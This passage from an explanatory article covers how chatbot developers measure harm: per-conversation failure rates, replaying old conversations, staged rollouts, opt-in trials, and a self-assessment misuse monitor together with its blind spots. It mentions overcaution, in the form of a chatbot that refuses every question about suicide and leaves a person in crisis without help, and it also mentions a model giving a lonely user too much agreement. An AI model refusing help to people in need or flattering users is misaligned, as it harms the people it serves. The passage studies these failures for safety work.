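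Under this rule, the failure rate depends on the length of the conversations. If each reply independently had a 2% chance of being inappropriate, a model would fail about 10% of conversations with five replies and 33% of those with twenty. Developers who use the rule should state how long the conversations were.

Anthropic also warns against relying on refusal rates. A chatbot that refuses every question about suicide would get a perfect score but leave a person in crisis without help. OpenAI made a similar mistake when it relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which are also easy to count but don't measure harm.

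OpenAI's replayed conversations often contain several turns, so they partly avoid the weakness of single prompts. But the earlier replies come from the old model. If that model refused a scammer's second request and the scammer gave up, the record contains no later requests on which to test the new model. A simulated scammer can keep asking, but simulated users tend to be easier to satisfy than real people, so each method can find failures that the other misses.

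### Harm before measurement

The ethical objection to testing on users is that someone has to be harmed before the developer can count the harm. Underreporting makes this worse. If users report one harmful reply in 25, then on average 25 people will have received one by the time the first report arrives, and there is about a 5% chance that none of the first 73 will report it.

One answer is staged access, in which the developer releases an update to a small share of users first. Suppose an update would harm one user in 100,000 each week, and the developer takes three days to notice and withdraw it. If all of the 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week in April 2025 had the update, about 2,100 would be harmed. If only 1% had it, about 21 would. But a smaller group also produces fewer reports, so the developer may take longer to notice the fault. Staging also fails if the developer watches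 the wrong signal. OpenAI's A/B test was a small first stage, and OpenAI's update passed it.

Asking for consent answers the objection more directly. People who join an opt-in trial know that the chatbot may misbehave, which ordinary users in an A/B test may not. But volunteers are probably more confident and more interested in technology than other users, which would again bias the sample. Users who let their conversations be used for training haven't agreed to have a riskier model tested on them. And volunteers can't consent for other people, such as the target of a scam.

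Monitoring can limit harm that has already begun. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that Anthropic uses on live conversations. After each reply, Claude follows an added instruction to assess whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request and how urgently a person should review it. With Claude Fable 5, the method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful and 94% of the most urgent ones, while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest.

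Those percentages measure agreement with another program, not with people. A false-alarm rate of 1% is also high when harm is rare. If one conversation in 1,000 were harmful, about 93% of the flags would be wrong, so reviewers would depend heavily on the urgency score. Zhang and colleagues report that the method has uncovered large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had missed. But it mainly targets users with harmful aims, so it could miss a lonely person who receives too much agreement but never asks for anything harmful.

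A developer can replay old conversations through a new model, count the unsafe replies and discard the model without harming users, because no user sees the replies. A company releasing its first chatbot has no old conversations, so it would have to use those from another source, such as WildChat, or begin with a small group of users.
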